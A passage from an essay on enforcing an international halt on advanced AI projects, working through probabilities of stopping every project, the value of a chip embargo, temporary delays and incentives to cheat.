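| Chance of stopping each project | All 5 stopped | All 10 stopped | All 20 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
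| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Sanctions stopped about 14% of the nuclear programmes that had already begun. Rules with a 95% chance of stopping each AI project would be far more successful, but with ten projects there would still be a 40% chance that they failed to stop at least one.

The table is too pessimistic in one important way, because it treats the projects' chances as independent when nearly all of them need chips from the same few factories. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the chip embargo holds and stops every project, and a 10% chance that it breaks down and each project then has an even chance of succeeding. The average project still fails 95% of the time, but the chance of stopping all ten is about 90%, instead of the 60% it would be if they failed independently. For twenty projects it is still about 90%. Effort spent on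 maintaining the embargo is therefore worth more than the same effort spent on stopping projects one by one.

Most projects that evaded the rules would not produce a superintelligence. They might run out of money or build another chatbot. If ten projects each had a 95% chance of being stopped, and one in ten of those that got through led to disaster, the total risk would be about 5%. That is still a terrible risk of human extinction, but it is much lower than the roughly 40% risk if every project that got through led to disaster.

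A halt can also be temporary. The MIRI plan is meant to hold until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. If the risk of a fatal failure were 2% a year, the world would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years and a 36% chance of getting through fifty. Delay is therefore valuable if somebody uses the time for that research, but a coalition with no idea how long the research will take can't say how good its enforcement has to be.

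If the alternative is an open race, imperfect enforcement should be compared with no enforcement, and it may be far better. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team itself warns that if only some parties join a halt, the most careful developers slow down while reckless ones carry on. A halt may also increase the reward for cheating. Eight hundred hidden warheads change little when two rivals have a thousand each, but they could be decisive in a world that had otherwise disarmed. This effect would be weaker for AI because members of the agreement would still have the permitted models and so would not start from zero.

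People who doubt that superintelligence would be fatal can accept a much looser standard. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks may be content with a few months' delay, which would give defenders time to repair their software. Suppose a second government thinks any project that escaped suppression would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With ten projects and a 95% chance of stopping each, it would put the total risk at about 0.5%, while someone certain that any escape would be fatal would put it at 40%. That second government might pay for inspections but would be very unlikely to go to war to reduce the risk further. The coalition would still need its chips, ports and intelligence.
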